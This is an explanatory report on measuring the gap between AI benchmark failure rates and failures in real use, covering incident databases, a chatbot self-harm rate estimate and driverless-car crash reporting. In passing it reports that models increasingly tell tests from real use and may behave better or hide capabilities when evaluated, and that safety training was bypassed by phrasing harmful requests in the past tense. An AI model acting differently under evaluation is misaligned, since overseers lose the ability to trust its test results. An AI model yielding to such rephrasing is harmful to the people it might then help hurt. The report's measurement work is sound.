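# Measuring the gap between AI benchmark results and failures in real use: the data required

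## What the gap is and what would count as a pair of measurements

Companies and independent evaluators often use benchmarks to test AI systems before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run outside real use. A system's benchmark failure rate is the share of those tasks it fails. Its field failure rate is the number of failures in real use, including unreported ones, divided by exposure. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, such as miles driven, faces scanned or assistant replies sent. The gap between benchmark results and failures in real use is the difference between these two rates.

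Computing the gap requires a pair of measurements, a benchmark failure rate and a field failure rate, for the same version of a system and the same kind of failure. If an assistant invents a source in 4 percent of its test answers and in 10 percent of its real ones, the gap is 6 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.5. The choice of scale matters when judging whether a gap is shrinking. Often one of the two rates doesn't exist. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied deployed agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In 75 percent of its case studies, the team had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Five teams had built their own benchmark.

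*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) separates the empirical error, which is the average error over the examples in the test set, from the expected error, which is the average over the whole population the examples came from. For the first to be a fair estimate of the second, the test examples must be independent of the model (it can't have trained on them), they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the score only estimates performance on new tasks from the same population, and it doesn't show whether users' tasks come from that population.

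### Failures, harms and reports

Much of the public evidence about AI failures consists of incident reports, which don't directly measure how often systems fail. Suppose a chat assistant wrongly tells someone that a train ticket is refundable. That is a failure, but it has no consequences if the person never buys the ticket. If they buy it and lose the money, the failure has led to an incident, which is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. If they then complain to a newspaper or a database, there may be a report. A record's reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in that record.

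Multiplying the steps together gives an identity:

reported incidents = exposure × field failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × reporting probability

"Harm" here has to include near harm, and each incident has to count once. The identity covers only harms that begin with a failure, so it excludes harm from a fake video that works as the fraudster wanted.

A hypothetical system handles 10 million tasks in its first year. It fails on 1 percent of them, one failure in 1,000 does harm, and one harmful incident in five reaches a public database. That makes 100,000 failures, 100 incidents and 20 reports. In the second year the system handles 60 million tasks and the database receives 60 reports. Reports have tripled while use has grown sixfold, so reports per task have halved. The change in the failure rate can't be worked out from this, because the database doesn't record what share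 of failures did harm or what share of incidents were reported.

| Change in the unobserved terms | Field failure rate in year two |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% (halved) |
| Reporting probability falls from 20% to 10% | 1% (unchanged) |
| Reporting probability falls from 20% to 5% | 2% (doubled) |
| Chance of harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 | 0.25% (quartered) |

We can infer that incidents have tripled if the reporting probability stayed constant. To infer that the system fails half as often, we must also assume that the chance of harm stayed constant. Neither assumption seems safe over a period of fast growth. The reporting probability may fall if journalists lose interest in invented citations after many similar cases, or rise if a new law requires companies to report. The chance of harm changes when people stop using a system to draft emails and start using it to approve payments.

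### How task mix alone makes a gap

A gap can appear even if the system performs exactly as well in use as it did in the test. All it takes is a different task mix, meaning different proportions of each kind of task. Write e for the error rate on a task type. Then:

benchmark loss = sum over task types of (share in test × e)

field loss = sum over task types of (share in use × e)

field loss − benchmark loss = sum over task types of (share in use − share in test) × e

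"Loss" here means the failure rate, with every failure counting the same. Say a customer-service agent fails on 2 percent of password resets and 20 percent of billing disputes, and the benchmark consists of 80 percent resets and 20 percent disputes. The benchmark failure rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent. A company whose customers bring 40 percent resets and 60 percent disputes will see 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 percent, a gap of 7.2 points. A company with 95 percent resets will see 2.9 percent and may conclude that the benchmark was too harsh. If the developer halves the failure rate on resets, the first company's rate falls to 12.4 percent and the benchmark rate falls to 4.8 percent, so the gap widens to 7.6 points even though the system improved.

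Gans (2026) builds an economic model on this mechanism in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). "Jagged" means that performance is uneven across tasks that look alike. In the model, field loss exceeds benchmark loss exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. In terms of the sum above, "most" has to mean that those tasks make up a larger share of the organisation's work than of the benchmark. A task type that makes up half of both adds nothing to the gap, however badly the system does on it.

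Gans (2026), in the first version of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to give a reason to expect models to do worse in real use than on benchmarks. The pylons are things the model knows. Between them it has to interpolate, and longer spans carry more risk. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is larger when pylons are scattered at random, because the span under a randomly placed walker is then on average twice the average span. In the alternating example, doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the way on the longer ones. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while headline scores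 improve.

This is theory, with no measured task mixes to support it, and the bridge argument applies to benchmarks that weight every span equally, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled real tasks would avoid the problem, but some evidence suggests that existing ones don't. According to the newsletter article *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped agent benchmarks onto statistics about US work. They found that the benchmarks lean towards software development, while most people's work is more varied.

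The same calculation works with the cost of errors in place of frequency. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the benchmark trap*, uses weather forecasting as its main example. Researchers often score AI weather models by averaging errors over a global grid, so a cell over the central Pacific counts as much as one over the North Sea, where errors cost energy companies money. The post describes this weighting gap as "almost never quantified". Gans proposes that providers publish performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the score to its own mix of tasks.

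### When the error rate itself changes

Reweighting fixes the gap only if e, the error rate on each type of task, is the same in the test as in use. The two rates will often differ, even for tasks with the same label. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from companies' actual requirements, describes production tasks as under-specified and constantly changing, and ordinary benchmarks as fixed, with explicit goals. A model may also have trained on the benchmark's questions, which lowers e in the test but not in use.

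**A different grader.** The grader is whoever or whatever decides that an output counts as a failure: a person, a test suite, another model. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, had a language model and human annotators judge the same 90 conversations with agents built at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The model used a checklist of statements that had to be true, which the annotators never saw. On the 30 mortgage conversations, the model recorded a 90 percent success rate and the annotators 97 percent, or three failures against one. The reported agreement of 87 percent between them implies that the one conversation the annotators failed wasn't among the model's three. Replacing the model's judgments with the annotators' therefore cut the benchmark failure rate by two thirds with no change in the system. The form of the answer can also affect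 the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

In real use, a model has users, tools and safeguards around it that a benchmark may leave out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* warns that testing a model alone, directly through its programming interface, gives a wrong picture of how safe it is when it runs as an agent. A filter may also block a bad reply, or a clerk may catch it. Each pair of measurements therefore needs a definition of what belongs to the system. If the filter is part of the system, a reply it blocks is not a failure. A bad reply caught by a clerk outside the system still counts as a failure, and the clerk's checking is counted as lowering the chance of harm.

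**Different behaviour under test.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model could behave better, or hide more of what it can do, when the setting looks like an evaluation.

### What the International AI Safety Report says

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has made "evaluation gap" a standard term in policy discussion. The term refers there to the failure of pre-release test performance to reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. This is broader than a difference between two failure rates because it also covers usefulness and dangerous capabilities.

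Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations of current testing. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named after, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark performance is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. Third, testers can't anticipate every way a system will fail. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

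They cite two studies for the claim about deployment. In the first, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In the second, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical replies across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

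Both findings support the report's claim that a model can score well and still behave badly. As the report presents them, neither gives the size of a gap. The warmth result shows that standard benchmarks miss a kind of error, but it includes no count of errors in real use. The medical result includes an exposure figure, which is rare and valuable, but the passage doesn't give the number of unsafe replies or a benchmark failure rate for the same kind of reply.

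Collections of cases have a similar limit. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases from education, healthcare, software and law and concludes that the divergence is systematic. The cases show how scores mislead but not how often, because a collection of divergences leaves out the systems that did about as well in use as in testing. Mondal and Bhardwaj are also interested in something broader than failure, which is how a system changes what a person can do. A student who finishes more exercises with a chatbot but learns less is worse off, even if the chatbot answered every question correctly.

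### Where the "37 percent gap" comes from

Some industry writing puts the gap between lab benchmarks and real deployment at 37 percent for enterprise agents. The figure appears in *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a Firstsource blog post, which says the underlying research drew on production data from AWS and other companies. The AI Accelerator Institute repeats the figure and links to the same research.

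That research is Mehta (2025). *Beyond Accuracy* introduced the CLEAR framework in November 2025 to score agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta did not measure the 37 percent, but attributes it to a 2024 AWS paper by "Liu et al." The paper listed under that name in the references is actually the one by Shu and colleagues.

The 37 percent in the AWS paper is the difference between a team of agents, which succeeded on 90 percent of 30 software-development scenarios, and a single agent, which succeeded on 53 percent. The difference was smaller in the other two domains, at 30 points for travel planning and 10 for mortgages. Language models played the users, simulated the tools and judged the results. Mehta's literature review reports the team's 90 percent correctly but puts single agents at 53 to 60 percent, which omits the 80 percent that the single agent reached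 on mortgages. The same sentence in the review calls the 37 percent a gap from lab to production.

In a separate experiment, Mehta ran six agent designs on 300 test tasks and had 15 people who lead AI deployments rate the results for readiness on a five-point scale. The CLEAR score correlated with those ratings at 0.83, against 0.41 for accuracy alone. The abstract says this predicts "production success", but the ratings are opinions about test output. Nobody in this chain measured a deployment, so the 37 percent figure should be dropped as an estimate of the gap.

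The AWS paper's two failure rates, 10 percent and 47 percent, are not a pair, because both come from benchmarks and they describe different systems. To pair the 10 percent rate with a field measurement, AWS would have to deploy the same team of agents, on the same model versions, to real customers and count their software requests. It would then draw a random sample of those sessions, apply the same standard of success with the same judge, and divide the failures by the number of sessions sampled. The benchmark rate would also need to be more precise. Three failures in 30 scenarios are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2 to 27 percent, so even a perfect field measurement of 20 percent would leave it unclear whether there was a gap.

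*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to obtain such a pair of measurements. Before releasing a new model, a developer has it continue real conversations from earlier deployments and predicts the rate of each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the developer compares each prediction with the rate users encounter.

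## AI incident databases: what they record, and an attempt to turn counts into rates

Only the company that runs a chatbot can replay its users' conversations, so outsiders have to start from the harms that become public. Two of the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both list many events without giving the rate at which they occur. In 2026 a group of researchers tried to estimate a rate, with chatbots and self-harm as their main case, and had to get almost all the data they needed from other sources.

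### How the two databases are built

AIID relies on people to submit documents, mostly news articles. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), incidents can be alleged or established and must involve harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If not, and the event is specific enough, they give it a number, write a short description and attach later reports to the same entry. A lawsuit or recall that follows doesn't normally get a new number. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents, or about five per incident.

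*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84 percent. Most of them submit what they come across in their own reading, so the count could change if a handful of people joined or stopped contributing.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Editors added 148 entries between May and July, 37 percent more than the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months to January. But entries are numbered in the order editors create them, and the events may be much older.

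The OECD monitor relies on software instead of contributors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a service that groups over 150,000 news articles a day into events. About 1,000 of these daily events concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.

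In the OECD's monitor, an incident involves actual harm, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard entry, for example, concerns the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons, which had not yet harmed anyone. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries in the monitor, of which 5,312 were hazards. By mid-September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards.

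The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that articles that appear later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The monitor also compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, which should catch some of the repeats. But news about an incident often comes in bursts. If a man dies in January after months of conversations with a chatbot, his family sues in March, and the company settles the following year, the monitor could have three entries for the same death.

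When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the apparent increase from nearly tenfold to threefold, and the threefold figure is based on only four cases.

The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning classifiers with language models in November 2024, and has been relabelling the earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, comparisons across that date may partly reflect the change of method.

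Both databases also include misuse, such as deepfake scams, so a researcher has to exclude those incidents before using either database to count harmful failures.

### What an entry contains

An AIID entry has fields for the title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems, along with an optional editor's note and the attached reports. OECD entries include a title, summary, type of harm, severity, affected stakeholders, industry and country. A researcher would need rather different information to pair an incident record with a benchmark result.

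| What a pair needs | AIID (guide of October 2026) | OECD monitor (published method) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Product or model name, if a source gives it | Not among the listed details |
| Configuration, such as tools, instructions and filters | No dedicated field | Not among the listed details |
| Exposure | No field | Not among the listed details |
| Benchmark result for the same kind of failure | No field | Not among the listed details |
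| Uses in which nothing went wrong | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

Some of this may appear in the text of an attached report, but an editor can't add what the journalist never found out. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. Developers usually know which version was running, so they could supply that detail if they cooperated.

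Uses without a failure are a harder problem, because a list of harms doesn't include them. Suppose AIID recorded every harmful error by a hiring tool, including the version number. The same list of 40 errors in a year would mean a rate of 4 percent if the tool made 1,000 decisions, and 0.0004 percent if it made 10 million.

AIID's rules also exclude most failures that do no harm. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is normally not an incident, and neither is a benchmark failure that stays inside testing. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually don't count it as a near harm, but they do if a nearby worker has to cut the power. These rules make sense for an archive of harm, but they prevent anyone from using it to work out what share of failures leads to harm.

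*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two additional sets of labels, one for types of harm and one for technical causes. Of more than 750 incidents in the database at the time, annotators had applied the harm labels to 214 and the cause labels to 188. The cause labels distinguish known causes from likely ones, because public reports often lack the technical facts. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes new fields for severity, causes and harms. These details would help someone investigate an incident, but they wouldn't supply the number of uses needed to calculate an incident rate.

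AIID's editors once planned to collect "variants", repeated incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). They hoped to assemble large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests. Such a set would be useful for checking whether a new version repeats an old mistake, but it would be of little use for estimating the old version's failure rate, because it would contain only failures.

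Companies could supply much of what is missing, and AIID has invited developers and deployers to submit their own accounts of incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that very few have done so. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AIID founder McGregor (2026) blames liability. A frank internal record of a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit against the company, so the firms that understand the failure best have a reason not to write it down. McGregor also notes that many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

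### Which harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages:

1. Someone can detect that harm has occurred.
2. Someone recognises AI as the cause.
3. A record of the harm comes into existence and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

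The reporting probability is the product of an incident's chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Small differences therefore compound. An incident with a 90 percent chance at every stage has a 53 percent chance of ending up in the database, while an incident with a 50 percent chance at every stage has a 1.6 percent chance, about 34 times lower.

Incident databases will probably record a well-known chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking customer if the screenshot goes viral, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The applicants may never learn that a model was involved, no single loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

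Few estimates of the reporting probability exist. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That figure covers consumer fraud in general, and it measures complaints to agencies rather than entries in an AI database. For driverless cars, US crash-reporting rules provide a second record that can be used to check AIID, but most other kinds of AI have no similar record.

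Some harms are hard to count even when they are well known. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Popular chatbots present a similar problem, because even a low rate of invented answers can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. A database can record these cases as one incident or separately, and the resulting counts will differ enormously.

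The reporting probability is also unlikely to stay constant, because both databases depend on the news. According to the OECD monitor's page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the monitor's data, sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it. Because these shares measure media coverage, a theme's share can fall while the harm itself becomes more common.

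### The denominator problem

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Without this denominator, a doubling of reported harms could mean more frequent failures, better reporting or detection, or twice as much use. Exposure data would correct only for the change in use, so a database that had it would still need to estimate the probability that a harm is reported.

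In Santoro's account, driverless cars are the exception because regulators can calculate a failure rate by dividing crashes by miles driven. For other uses of AI, it's often unclear what the denominator should be. For deepfakes, it could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but a failure rate would require the number of decisions that AI influenced, which nobody publishes.

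In healthcare, the choice of denominator could change the apparent risk by orders of magnitude. Santoro considers three options: every model output, every clinical decision to which an AI recommendation contributed, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. If one adverse outcome occurred in 10,000 encounters, each with 200 model outputs and four AI-assisted decisions, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 encounters, 1 in 40,000 decisions or 1 in 2 million outputs. Any of these could be reasonable, but a benchmark that scores single outputs can be compared only with the rate per output. Santoro prefers none of them outright, but notes that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic health records flagged them, which most records don't. He also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, since an average can hide a high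 rate in one group.

AIID's creators can reply that they built it to help prevent repeated harms, not to measure rates. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the database, gives the example of a hypothetical product manager who looks up past harms and writes product requirements to reduce the risk of a repeat. One well-documented case can be enough for that. McGregor started the project in late 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes, and his model is aviation, where investigators study individual accidents. If a camera system mistakes the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, the designers of the next system can test for that error without knowing how often it happens.

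This seems right, but frequency starts to matter once a team has to decide which of 1,600 known problems to fix first. It also matters for another of McGregor's claims, that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure and support this, because showing that products are getting safer per use requires rates. McGregor and Atherton are more careful in their guide from later in 2026, where they warn against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

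### From counts to a rate: chatbots and self-harm

Santoro took up the problem while advising a project by AIID, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact. Several of Mengesha's co-authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce. Mengesha and colleagues first put the question in a standard form: how many risk events happen in a given period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm? Here the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The periods are the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

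Mengesha and colleagues' "harm per exposure" is a field failure rate, because the risk event they call a harm is a bad reply, which is a failure of the system.

In the first attempt, which used the databases, a language model read AIID entries, decided which ones matched the question and estimated how many instances of harm each contained. It found two matching entries for 2024, with one suicide each. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances in total. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests in which researchers had elicited bad replies, and three were composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event.

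Two of the composites account for nearly the whole increase. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms, including self-harm. The OpenAI statement gives exposure, the number of people who might receive a bad reply, so it should not be included in a count of bad replies. The same thing happened with deepfake investment scams, where 21 entries for 2025 gave a range of 23 to 970,166 victims.

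Mengesha and colleagues compared the language model's judgments with those of human raters and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But that comparison covered whether an entry matches the question, and the problem here is the number of instances per entry. They also describe the AIID counts as consistent with a rising trend. Their tool is supposed to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, so the two entries for 2024 were too few to report any trend. AIID's current guide advises editors to classify aggregate studies without identifiable events as issues, a separate category, which may reduce the problem of multiple instances per entry in future.

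For the main estimate they combined other sources. The calculation for December 2025 goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, of whom about 18 percent, or 153 million, were in the US.
2. ChatGPT received a little over 60 percent of visits to the main chatbots, which suggests about 243 million weekly US users across all of them.
3. OpenAI had found that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At one conversation each, that makes about 365,000 relevant conversations a week, or 1.6 million in the month.
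4. If 8 percent of these go badly, there were about 130,000 undesired responses that month.

Annual relevant conversations rise from about 4 million to 12 million, and annual undesired responses from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate falls from 60 percent to 33 percent, a relative drop of 44 percent, but undesired responses still increase because use grows faster than the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and a falling rate "mitigating". Their other categories are "escalating" (both rise), "concentrating" (exposure falls while the rate rises) and "receding" (both fall).

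Mengesha and colleagues then treat each yearly total as uncertain, by a factor of two for undesired responses and 1.5 for conversations, so the 4 million could plausibly be anything from 2 to 8 million. A program draws thousands of random values from these ranges and records which category each draw falls into. A final step moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws differ in the direction of a trend. The resulting weights are 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating. Without the final step, the same inputs would give roughly 82 percent for mitigating and 14 percent for escalating. The weights depend heavily on the two factors, which they describe as rough estimates.

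### Testing the estimate

The failure rate is the weak point. Mengesha and colleagues assume that 60 percent of relevant conversations went badly until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They derived these figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which includes results on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

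The estimate multiplies a benchmark failure rate by usage, on the assumption that the failure rate in real use is the same, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the two rates. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably far too high, since ordinary conversations should go wrong less often than ones selected for difficulty. If the real-use rate were a tenth of the benchmark rate, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

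Mengesha and colleagues put more trust in the trend, arguing that a stable bias cancels out when one year's rate is divided by another's. That works if the field rate is always the same fraction of the test rate. Even if it isn't, the trend has some protection, because the entire improvement in 2025 comes from the newer models in the last five months. Spreading the growth in users evenly over the year reproduces their totals and puts about four fifths of the undesired responses for 2025 before August, when the assumed failure rate was the same 60 percent as in 2024. If the ratio of field to test failure rates were three times as high for the newer models as for the older ones, the rate for 2025 would still be about 47 percent, below the 60 percent for 2024.

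The direction of the change therefore depends mainly on whether the newer models failed less often than the older ones, and whether other companies' chatbots changed in a similar way to ChatGPT. The size of the fall is much less certain. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult self-harm conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model. The assumed rates imply a fall of 87 percent between the same two models. Using the clinicians' figure instead gives a 2025 failure rate of about 42 to 49 percent, depending on the assumption about the August version.

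Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, undesired responses peaked at around 650,000 in July and had fallen by four fifths, to about 130,000, by December. That is close to the figure for January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many US users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals within a period. Because it missed this one, they concluded that the absolute number of failures was increasing.

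### What OpenAI measured in production traffic

The same OpenAI post contains something closer to a real pair. Besides the test results, it estimates how far undesired responses fell in production traffic between the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August 2025 and the update of 3 October. It does this for three kinds of conversation, with these results:

| Kind of conversation | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Fall in tests | Fall in production traffic |
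|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For self-harm, the failure rate fell about as much in the tests as in real use, which lends some support to Mengesha and colleagues' figures for the autumn. For the other two categories, the tests overstated the improvement. After the update, 11 percent of the test failures on psychosis and mania remained, compared with 35 percent of the failures in real use. The ratio of the field failure rate to the test failure rate therefore roughly tripled, as it did for emotional reliance.

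The way OpenAI built the tests may explain part of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. A test made from a model's failures will make that model look worse than it is, and a successor will tend to score better even if it is no safer overall, because it will fail on partly different cases. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new in October, so this selection may have lowered the August version's scores most on those tests. Test results and real use agree best on self-harm, for which OpenAI already had tests. Three data points are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, OpenAI used the same written descriptions of good and bad behaviour to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have improved most on cases that resemble the tests.

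The agreement between test and production results on self-harm depends on the test chosen. Two other tests in the addendum check only for forbidden content. In these, failures fell from 12.6 to 6.7 percent (a 47 percent drop) on conversations about users' intent to harm themselves, and from 19.5 to 11 percent (a 44 percent drop) on requests for self-harm instructions. Both drops are well below the 65 percent drop in production traffic. OpenAI attributes the production figure for self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, and the post mentions sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Tests of the model alone would miss the effect of that routing.

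Finding the relevant conversations is difficult. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 relevant ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. A failure rate among the flagged messages would mostly describe ordinary conversations unless reviewers removed the false alarms first. Reviewers also disagree with each other. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

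The main limitation is that OpenAI published only the percentage falls in production traffic, not the rates themselves. The figures show how the ratio between the field rate and the test rate changed, but not whether the two rates moved closer together. For psychosis and mania, the share of relevant replies that were undesired fell from 73 percent to 8 percent in the test, and by 65 percent in real use. If the August rate in real use was 7 percent, it fell to about 2.5 percent, and the gap shrank from 66 percentage points to under 6. If it was 73 percent, the same as in the test, it fell to about 26 percent, and a gap of 18 points opened up. The first case seems much more likely, given how OpenAI chose the test conversations. OpenAI could confirm this by publishing the number of relevant production conversations it reviewed for each version and how many of them contained an undesired response.

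## Driverless cars and police face recognition: fields that count every use

In the US, driverless cars are only partly the exception Santoro considers them to be. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but not their mileage. The best-known crash rate exists because one company, Waymo, chooses to publish how far its cars drive.

Police face recognition also has a usable count, since the software logs the faces it scans. Unlike driverless cars, it has an independent test of the same system with published error rates.

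### The reporting rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) now requires companies on NHTSA's list to report a crash on a public road if an automated driving system was running at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report the crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some cases even if it doesn't, such as when no other vehicle was involved. Companies must report even unverified information they receive, and they risk fines of up to $27,874 a day if they don't.

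The probability that a serious driverless-car crash is reported should therefore be close to one. Reporting is less certain for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the makers of these systems may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, so a company whose cars send back more data may appear to have more crashes.

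A pair of measurements needs the amount of driving and the version of the driving system, but the order doesn't guarantee that either is public. Companies don't have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA publishes counts without adjusting for exposure. The report form asks for the version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential.

California's rules go further. The state has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions since 2014, and to report their test mileage each year. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced wider rules in April 2026, some of which take effect over the following months. Companies must report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Police can also send a company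 a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Some of these events are failures that harm nobody and wouldn't appear in crash reports.

### Turning crashes into a rate

A crash rate per mile can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and the two are easy to confuse. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. A company's fleet data give the rate of crashed vehicles, because the company counts only its own cars' crashes and miles. For the US as a whole in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the crash rate of 1.9 makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

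Human drivers and robotaxi companies also report different crashes. A driver who scrapes a bumper often tells nobody, whereas a robotaxi company has sensors, lawyers and a legal duty to report. To correct for this, researchers can either add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count or remove from the robotaxi count the crashes that a person wouldn't have reported.

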